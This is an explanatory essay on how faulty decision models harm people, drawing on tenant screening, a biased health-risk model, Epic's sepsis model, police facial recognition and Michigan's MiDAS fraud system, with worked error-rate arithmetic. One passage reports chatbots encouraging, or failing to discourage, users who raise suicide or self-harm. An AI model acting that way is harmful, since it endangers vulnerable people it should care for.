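# How faulty models harm people, and whether seeing into a model prevents it

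## Models, their errors and what can be made visible

Landlords, employers, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices now use computer models to help decide how to treat people. A model is a rule or trained program that turns data about a case into a score, a prediction, a decision or a piece of text. Some models are short lists of weighted factors, and others are neural networks with billions of internal numbers. All of them make mistakes, which mostly harm people who neither chose the model nor run it. A common proposal for protecting these people is to make the model's workings visible so that somebody can see a mistake and stop it, but how well that works depends a good deal on who can see what.

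In May 2021 a property management company turned down an application for an apartment in Massachusetts from Mary Louis, a security guard, based on the output of a tenant-screening program called SafeRent. According to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), the program gave Louis a score of 324, the company required at least 443, and the 11-page report behind the score did not explain how the program had calculated it. The company's staff saw the number and the word "DECLINE". Louis's landlord of 17 years vouched that she paid on time, and a public housing voucher would have covered part of the rent. When she offered her references, the staff replied that they could not "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening".

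The company, like the applicant, seems to have known very little about how the score was calculated. Louis and others sued. In their complaint, which NCLC (2022), a US consumer-law centre, has published, they say that applicants get a score between 200 and 800 and that landlords choose a cut-off without knowing how SafeRent calculates the score. One landlord wrote of rejected applicants: "We do not know why they were denied". The people who knew the formula worked at SafeRent, and the plaintiffs say they had left vouchers out of it. These are allegations. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and maintains that its scores are lawful.

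### The people around a model

SafeRent is the developer here, because it builds or trains the model. The management company is the operator, because it uses the model's output. Louis is the affected person, someone an operator makes decisions about or acts upon using that output. An outside examiner is an auditor, journalist, researcher, court or regulator who inspects a model without running it.

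Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, divide the roles more finely. They split the operator in two, separating whoever enters the data and reads the result from the "executor" who makes the decision. In their example of a bank, the clerk who talks to a loan applicant does the first job and the senior staff behind the lending rules do the second, while a judge who consults a risk score before granting bail does both. They also add the people whose records were used as training data, who may not know it. They argue that it only makes sense to call a system interpretable if you say to whom, because people in each role want something different from it. A loan applicant wants to know what to change to get a better score. The lender worries that an applicant who knows this will game the system, which is a legitimate reason for secrecy.

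The split between operating and deciding also explains a muddle in Louis's case. The management company told her that the software alone had rejected her, while SafeRent's report indicated that the company had set the minimum score. SafeRent's position was that landlords make the decision; as Fortune (2024) reported, the judge declined to dismiss the claims against it. The minimum score is an example of a threshold, the cut-off at which the operator flags a case or acts on it. (SafeRent's customers reject people below the line. Many risk models run the other way, and flag people above it.)

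Developers train a model on past cases to predict a recorded outcome, called the label. The label may be a poor stand-in for what the operator cares about. Credit history weighs heavily in SafeRent's scores, but according to the complaint, credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan, which is a different obligation from rent.

### Two ways to count the same mistakes

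In an invented example, a landlord uses a model to screen 100 applicants, 10 of whom would stop paying rent. The model flags 20 as bad risks. Sorting the applicants by what the model predicted and what would have happened gives a four-cell table that statisticians call a confusion matrix.

| | Would stop paying | Would pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) | 20 |
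| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 78 (true negatives) | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The model is right about 86 people in 100. Of the 90 people who should not be flagged, it flags 12, a false positive rate of 13%. Those same 12 people make up 60% of the 20 it flags in total, so its false discovery rate is 60% and most of its flags are wrong. A reliable tenant who wants to know her chance of being flagged before she applies needs the false positive rate, while a landlord looking at a flagged file needs the false discovery rate, which is the chance that the flag is wrong.

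What links the two is the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among the people screened. Write *b* for the base rate, *t* for the share of real bad risks that the model catches and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*].

With *b* at 10%, *t* at 80% and *f* at 13.3%, the false discovery rate is the 60% given above. The same model would have a rate of 14% if half of all applicants were bad risks, and 94% if one in a hundred were.

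Two British police forces have unintentionally run something close to this experiment. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got a single alert, which was false, giving a false alert rate of about 0.0003% of faces. London's Metropolitan Police reported the same rate on more than three million faces, according to figures in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. But the Met also made 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). With roughly ten false alerts, its false discovery rate was probably 1% or less, compared with 100% for the transport police. One alert is far too few to estimate a rate, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts when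 hardly anyone on the watchlist walks past the camera.

The choice of rate can also decide an argument about whether a product works. *Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in Roseville, California, 71% of the alerts that number-plate cameras sent police about stolen cars or felonies came from misread plates. The vendor, Flock Safety, answered that its software reads over 96% of plates correctly in good conditions, and blamed old hardware and badly placed cameras. The two figures could both be correct, because Flock's covers every car that drives by, and nearly all of those cars trigger no alert.

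Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but tends to increase the other. If the invented landlord flagged only the 10 applicants with the worst scores, the landlord might catch 6 bad risks and turn away 4 good tenants. That would lower the false discovery rate to 40% but let 4 bad risks through instead of 2. Whoever sets the threshold therefore chooses the balance between the two kinds of error, whether or not they realize it.

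Filling in the table, however, requires knowing what all 100 people would have done. A real landlord never learns whether a rejected applicant would have paid, so the landlord's records don't show that 12 people were wrongly flagged.

### Six kinds of visibility

Visibility, in the broad sense, is any information about a model beyond its output. The most basic kind is knowing that a model is in use, which operators normally do and affected people often do not. Louis learned this from her rejection email. In a January 2026 class action against Eightfold, whose hiring software Microsoft and PayPal use, the plaintiffs allege that job applicants received no such notice. According to the National Law Review, they say the software scored people from zero to five and discarded the low scorers before a human reviewed them. They also say that applicants could not view or correct the information about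 them, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Documentation sets out what a model is for, what data it uses and how it performed in tests. Developers write it, and operators may receive some of it with the product. Outsiders sometimes have to sue for this kind of information. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, went to court for information about an AI programme that helps decide in advance which treatments Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, will pay for. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) reported on the records that October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

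An after-the-fact explanation uses a separate method to account for one of a model's outputs, for example with a heat map over an X-ray or a list of the inputs that counted most. It usually goes to the operator. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, distinguish explanations made for the end user from those that help a developer examine the model. Affected people tend to get less. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested two recruitment platforms and found little or no explanation of how the software turned a CV into a score. It also found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, a fault that outsiders could detect by submitting a CV twice.

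A readable model, such as a points system, needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow how each input changes the output. The developer can always read such a model, but others can read it only if the developer discloses it, a condition that discussions of readable models tend to leave out. SafeRent describes its product as "rules-based", which suggests that it is fairly readable, but the complaint alleges that SafeRent withholds the weights from landlords, applicants and the public.

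With access to the code and internals, an examiner can also trace the path to a decision and search systematically for inputs that break the model. Biecek and Samek rank tests of a model partly by how much access the tester has. At their fourth level, the tester has limited access and must look for weak points from outside. At the fifth, the tester has full access, including to the gradients, which measure how a tiny change in an input or an internal number would change the output. Developers have full access to their own models. Outside examiners get it by agreement, by court order or when a developer publishes the model, and affected people almost never get it.

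An examiner needs records of outcomes to fill in a confusion matrix, but operators and developers mostly keep these records to themselves. The Markup, a news outlet, found errors in tenant screening in the United States but could not check the industry's assurance that they were not systemic, because the screening companies do not provide their error rates. Some police forces do publish records of outcomes. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows that cameras in the city centre on 29 December 2025 scanned 34,400 faces and raised 11 alerts, none of them classed as false, and three arrests followed. But the register has no column for wanted people whom the cameras missed.

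### Four conditions for prevention

For any of this information to prevent an injury, four things have to go right, and each can be put as a question to the evidence:

1. Does the fault show in what is visible?
2. Does somebody who looks at it recognise it as a fault?
3. Does that knowledge reach a person able to act on it?
4. Does it get there before the harm does?

In Louis's case the leasing staff could not recognise the fault, because they had only a total score and a recommendation. Louis did recognise it. She told The Guardian that the program had information about her credit card debts, but "it didn’t know I always pay my rent". She took her evidence to staff, who said they had no power to use it. The Markup found that a screening company has 30 days to respond to a request for correction, and by then the landlord may have rented the apartment to someone else. The settlement that bars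 SafeRent from scoring voucher holders for five years was approved in November 2024, three and a half years after Louis was rejected.

The four conditions form a chain, which limits how much any single study can prove. If each condition holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have held, all four hold only 41% of the time, and making one of them certain raises this to 51%. An experiment in which people spot more errors is evidence only about the second condition.

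Disclosure can still help. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research on US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. The paper also stresses that disclosure holds a company to account only if those who receive it can impose consequences, which is the third condition.

### What incident collections can and cannot show

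Much of what the public knows about harm from models comes from collections of reported cases. The largest include the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone, and a monitor that automatically sorts news stories, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body. These collections are good evidence that a kind of harm occurs, and often of how it occurs. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which AI leads to injury.

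Incident databases cannot show how often AI systems harm people. The SafeRent case counts as a single incident, although the class included more than 400 tenants. More fundamentally, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count combines how often people use AI systems, the harm per use and the share of harms that anyone reports. A rise in the count could come from any of the three.

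Reporting is very uneven. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry: somebody must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the report must be picked up by the database and judged to be in scope. Sudden and dramatic harms to articulate English speakers pass these filters easily. In their example of a harm that does not, a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, until its owner replaces it and nobody ever names the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says that slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce an event to report, and that no entry contains a child's own account.

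The reports also come from few sources. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits one editor with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total, and the next named contributor with 93. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings, the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2%. Press attention also affects the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public excitement about AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy, and suggests that under-reporting dominates.

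Without the number of uses, incident counts can rise even as the rate of harm falls. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which US users bring thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a chatbot and it encourages them or fails to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, they estimate, these harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about a third. The estimate relies on OpenAI's published figures and assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and they rate their confidence as medium.

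Developers and operators hold most figures of this kind. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting audit data and logs of near misses, the failures that somebody caught in time, from the organisations that deploy AI. Without those, an incident count gives a minimum for the amount of harm but almost no information about how likely the next applicant is to be harmed.

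## How a model comes to give wrong outputs

A model can go wrong in four common ways. It can predict the wrong thing, as SafeRent's program did if the plaintiffs are right that the company used credit history to judge whether somebody would pay the rent. An operator can use it somewhere unlike the place that supplied its training data. It can raise mostly false alarms because what it looks for is rare. And it can repeat the mistakes of the people whose past decisions it learned from. The four overlap, and a model that hundreds of American hospitals use to predict sepsis has had all of them to some degree. They are worth separating because information that exposes one can be useless against another.

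### Predicting the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use models to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these models, which KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified as a product of the company Optum. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers were applying such tools to about 200 million people a year.

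The model took in a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For the other patients above the 55th, their own doctor considered whether to enrol them.

The label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. This choice was standard in the industry and seemed reasonable, since sicker people tend to cost more. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, so the gap probably came from difficulty with transport or getting time off work, distrust of the health system, or the way doctors treated them. Any model that predicted costs accurately would therefore rate Black patients as healthier than equally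 sick White patients.

The researchers found this by comparing the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their health records. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same scores. To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated swapping the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

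That figure measures the size of the bias rather than what a better model could achieve, because the simulation used how ill the patients turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the hospital's data, identical except for the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model's highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of the hospital's total costs and 14.8% of the chronic illness, compared with 16.5% and 10.5% for the total-cost model's group.

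Doctors could have corrected the scores but mostly did not. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers then took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They tested the change on the developer's data, and the published study describes releasing a corrected product only as a goal. New York's health and financial regulators also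 wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, according to press reports listed in the AI Incident Database.

Explaining individual scores would probably not have revealed the problem. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that an explanation would have shown the importance of cost but not the unequal access to care that made cost misleading. Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the problem too. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so judged by cost, the developer's own measure, the model treated both groups alike. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (September 2026) argues that the model would also have passed the usual checks on whether a measure is valid, because cost would have counted as a reliable measure.

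If the documentation names the label, an informed reader can suspect that the target is wrong without seeing the model's internals. Records of health, as opposed to spending, can confirm the suspicion. Obermeyer and his co-authors later wrote a guide for organisations that use such models, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. The guide divides algorithmic bias into two categories, calls the wrong target "far more common" than the other, and tells readers to look at what the algorithm predicts before they look at its inputs.

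Researchers have since tried to detect bad labels before anyone builds a product with them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, from September 2025, tests a measure based on how easily a model can learn from each subgroup's data. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed sharply between Black and White patients when the label was total cost (a gap of 0.47), but the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. A developer could run this comparison at the design stage, but would need a second candidate label and a record of each patient's race.

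A bad proxy can cause harm even without machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, treated a person's average income over a year as their income in each fortnight. Language models have a similar problem, because they are trained to produce text that resembles human writing, and such text can still be fabricated.

### Moving a model to a new setting

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive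 power*.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. The main measure in such tests is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers found 0.63.

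At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), yet it still raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they ignored every repeat alert. The model would have added little to ordinary care, because it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had failed to treat promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

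Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would be appropriate for doctors and nurses. But a higher threshold would also have made the model miss more cases, and it already missed two thirds of them. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, whereas the Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to the government's. Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore comes from how cases were labelled, and we cannot tell from the Michigan result alone how much came from the change of hospital.

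Better evidence on that comes from a 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network, all running the same model. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained the results for each hospital. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The two hospitals with the worst results had the most sepsis, about 12% of patients against 4% to 8% at the others. Pooling these hospitals with two Michigan studies gave an average AUROC of 0.65. Performance does not always drop this way in outside tests. An Epic model that predicts when a patient will deteriorate scored 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported.

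The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a kind of logistic regression, in essence a weighted sum of the inputs, so it was fairly easy to read for anyone who was shown the weights by Epic. A careful reader might have noticed that the inputs included antibiotics, which doctors usually order because they already suspect an infection. This mattered in a 2024 test cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), where the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, worse than chance, once the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. But the weights were the same in all nine hospitals, so a hospital could not have learned from them whether its AUROC would be 0.54 or 0.72.

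Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to read than a weighted sum, and hospitals can adjust or retrain it on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in New England.

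| Test | Version | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The less readable model was better in all four systems, and this time the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Training on local patients probably explains much of that, although the studies did not test the second version without it. Hospitals still differed widely. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A hospital that used another's threshold could miss far more sepsis than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

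Operators can find a fault of this kind by checking the model's outputs against outcome records from the place where they will use it. Mass General Brigham collected such records in a silent trial, in which the model scored patients and stored the results for more than five months without showing them to clinicians. The hospital group therefore learned the error rates before anyone acted on a prediction. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. They also report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

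A new setting can be a different group of people in the same place. Researchers calibrated SCORE2, a European calculator of heart-disease risk, to the average risk in each of four regions of Europe. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, from October 2025, cites Dutch analyses in which SCORE2 performed worse for poorer people and for people of non-Dutch origin. An operator who looked only at the average error for the Netherlands would miss this, so the outcome records have to be detailed enough to break down by group.

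### Looking for something rare

A model can have the right target, work as well as it did in testing, and still be wrong about most of the people it flags when the base rate is low. The formula given earlier for the false discovery rate follows from counting the flags. If an operator screens *N* people at a base rate of *b*, there are *Nb* real cases. A model with sensitivity *t* correctly flags *Ntb* of them. At a false positive rate of *f*, it also wrongly flags *Nf*(1 − *b*) of the other *N*(1 − *b*) people. Dividing the wrong flags by all flags cancels *N* and gives the formula.

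A hypothetical benefits office has 10,000 applicants, 3% of whom have made an error in their application. Its model catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the other applicants.

| | Application has an error | Application is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,210 people flagged, 970 have done nothing wrong, which is 80%. The developer could still truthfully advertise that the model is right about 90% of applicants. (A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 97%.)

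Catching more of the errors would barely help, because 76% of the model's flags would be wrong even if it caught all 300. The false positive rate matters more than the sensitivity because it applies to 9,700 people rather than 300. The office would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to about 2.5% to make half the flags correct, and to below 0.3% to make nine in ten correct.

A second check can remove some of the false flags. Among the flagged applicants, the base rate is 20% rather than 3%. If a caseworker reviewed all 1,210 files and was exactly as accurate as the model, 192 real errors and 97 correct applications would remain flagged, and the false discovery rate would drop to 34%. The office would also miss 48 real errors that the model had flagged. This calculation assumes that the caseworker's mistakes are independent of the model's. A caseworker who reads the same misleading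 record, or who defers to the flag, will clear far fewer of the 970 correct applications.

The sepsis trial at Mass General Brigham resembles the invented example. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits, the model caught 82.4% of cases, and its false positive rate was 19.3%. Putting these figures into the formula gives a false discovery rate of about 89%. Dutta and colleagues observed the same rate, with 11.4% of flags correct. No threshold raised the share of correct flags above 50%, even when it was set so high that few patients reached it.

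The AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common the condition is. Among the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, and Oregon Health & Science University had 0.85. Yet 26% of the alerts in Oregon were correct, compared with only 20% in Cleveland, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review from August 2025, therefore recommends using sensitivity and the share of correct alerts, both measured at the threshold that clinicians will use.

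Access to the model's internals does not help with this fault, because the base rate depends on the people the operator screens. An operator with a fair idea of the base rate needs only the documented sensitivity and false positive rate to estimate, before using the model, what share of its flags will be wrong. Once the model is in use, the operator can count the wrong flags, which requires records only for the people flagged. This is the easiest of the four faults to expose, provided somebody checks the flags properly and records the results.

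How much a high false discovery rate matters depends on what staff do after the model flags a patient. If a nurse rechecks eight patients and finds one case of sepsis, the hospital may consider that a good use of time. Dutta and colleagues found that the model had a net benefit only where a false alarm had little consequence, and they warn of unnecessary treatment for the majority who do not have sepsis.

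### Learning from past decisions

Medical costs were a poor measure of need, but the records of those costs were accurate. In other cases the label is meant to record what the operator cares about, but it is wrong because a person made a mistake or never checked.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 households in each of two districts are claiming money they are not entitled to. Inspectors check half the households in the first district and a tenth in the second, and catch every false claim in the households they check. The records then contain 25 false claims from the first district and 5 from the second. A model trained on these records, with unchecked households entered as honest, will rate people in the first district as five times as risky. If the welfare office then sends its inspectors where the scores are highest, next year's records will be even more lopsided. Amsterdam, for example, used its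 own past investigations to train a model for screening welfare applications.

Obermeyer and colleagues point to the same weakness in policing and hiring models. Policing models predict recorded crime, so they reflect where the police have been looking. Hiring models predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings. In medicine, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts diabetes from doctors' diagnoses. Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than White patients in similar health, so more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed. The model will then underestimate their risk, even if it predicts diagnoses perfectly. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) describes the same problem when doctors test some groups less than others. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (July 2026) warns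 that diagnoses in the records now used to build AI models may reflect a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources as much as the patient's disease.

Leaving race out of the inputs does not remove the bias. Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, note that a person's number of previous offences can on its own carry the effects of biased policing. They add that studying the data more closely may not reveal the causes, because quite different chains of cause and effect can produce identical datasets. They advise gathering evidence from outside the dataset, for instance by sending out two invented patient profiles that differ only in whether the name is associated with a particular ethnic group, and by asking people who know how the records were made.

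This fault is harder to expose than the others because it also affects the outcome records. In the example of the two districts, an examiner who tested the model against the inspectors' files would find that it predicted them very well. Documentation helps if it states who produced each label and which people nobody checked. The examiner also needs a new measurement that does not depend on the old decisions, such as inspections of randomly chosen households in both districts.

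Epic trained the first version of its sepsis model to predict sepsis at the moment clinicians recognised it, and, as Singh put it, "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". The second version uses a stricter clinical definition, but that definition counts an infection only if somebody ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used the same definition to test the model. They acknowledge that their study leaves out patients who had sepsis but never received treatment, so their figures cannot show whether the model would have found the people who most needed an alert.

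Turning the alerts on may also make the model appear more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help to get the patient recorded as a case of sepsis. Two findings offer some reassurance. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, and the AUROC was not noticeably lower in the silent trial at Mass General Brigham, where no doctor saw the scores. But a silent trial still misses patients who had sepsis and were not treated for it. To find them, doctors would have to review charts by hand, including those of patients nobody had suspected of having sepsis.

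## How a wrong output becomes an injury

A wrong score harms people only when someone acts on it. In the best-documented cases, an operator treated a model's output as fact, left the affected person to disprove it, and imposed the penalty before anyone reviewed the evidence. The person's losses then grew, and the authorities took months or years to correct the mistake. The sequence is much the same for models ranging from a crude income-averaging rule to face-matching software, which suggests that a good part of the harm comes from the procedures around a model.

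### A lookalike becomes a suspect

London's police cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and raise an alert only when a face is similar enough to one on the list. Detectives who have a picture of an unknown suspect instead search a large collection of photographs of known people for the faces that look most like the suspect's. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, describes how this works in a lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman. According to its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the software turns the suspect's picture into a numerical code, compares it with the code of every stored photograph, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The detective gets a list of the highest scorers, which may contain dozens or even hundreds of faces.

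At most one person on that list is the suspect. If the suspect's photograph isn't in the collection, everyone on the list is innocent, and the person at the top is just the closest lookalike. A bigger collection is more likely to include the suspect, but it also contains closer lookalikes. FACES, a system that Florida police forces share, held more than 38.5 million driver's licence photographs and mugshots in 2022. If only one stranger's photograph in a million resembled the suspect closely enough to get a high score, a search of FACES would still find about 38 of them. This is an extreme case of the low base rate problem, because there is at most one right answer among millions of photographs.

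A "93% match" can mislead because it measures how close two codes are on a scale the developer chose, not the chance that the two pictures show the same person. If the suspect and 38 strangers all scored 93%, a detective who picked one of them at random would be right less than 3% of the time.

Dillon became a suspect because of a facial recognition score. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. The complaint alleges that an officer photographed a screen showing the surveillance footage, and that a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran this poor image, or one like it, through a facial recognition program. The sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". He allegedly did not say how many other candidates the search had returned, what they had scored or how bad the picture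 was. Police then showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who was "100%" sure that the man was Dillon. A judge signed a warrant, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home in August 2024.

The manager's choice was not independent confirmation of the match. The software had picked Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage, and the police, as is usual, filled the rest of the lineup with people who looked like Dillon, five in this case. A witness who honestly remembered the culprit would therefore tend to choose Dillon. The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs in this way.

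The investigating officer also had evidence pointing away from Dillon, according to the complaint. The manager had described the culprit as a regular customer. Dillon had said over the phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. A search of number-plate readers had found neither of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side. The complaint alleges that the officer told the judge none of this. If that is right, the judge could have seen from the omitted evidence that the face-matching software had probably made a mistake, without understanding how it worked, and could have stopped the arrest.

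Police policy already said that a match was not enough. Jacksonville Beach's written order called FACES search results "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to determine identity themselves. But the ACLU argues that the order did not say what evidence they needed to do so, and that an officer could therefore reasonably have thought a lineup built around the match would be enough. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2023) warns that facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. In a Reno, Nevada, case, the arresting officer testified that a match needed corroboration and that he had none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

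In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky treated the same principle as a constitutional rule. Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued a detective in the town of Florence who, he says, identified him as a cheque fraudster from a face recognition match alone. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit because the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law.

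The detective denies wrongdoing, and a ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration; in Dillon's case, the police could cite a witness. According to the ACLU, Detroit and Indiana have addressed this gap by prohibiting arrests based only on a match followed by a photo lineup.

### Silence as an admission

Unlike Dillon, who got a phone call, most of the people Michigan accused of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015 had no chance to respond before the state decided they were guilty.

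In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. The system had cost about $47 million, and as the agency introduced it, it laid off a third of its staff, including almost all of its fraud investigators. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, explains why MiDAS flagged so much apparent fraud. Some records had not transferred properly from the old computer system, and MiDAS did not take in recent paper documents. It also averaged people's income over a quarter, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged income over a year.

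A hypothetical worker earns $650 a week for the first eight weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other five, truthfully reporting no earnings for those weeks. She earns $5,200 in the quarter, an average of $400 a week over the 13 weeks. A program that compares this average with her reports will wrongly find $400 of undeclared income in each of the five weeks she was out of work.

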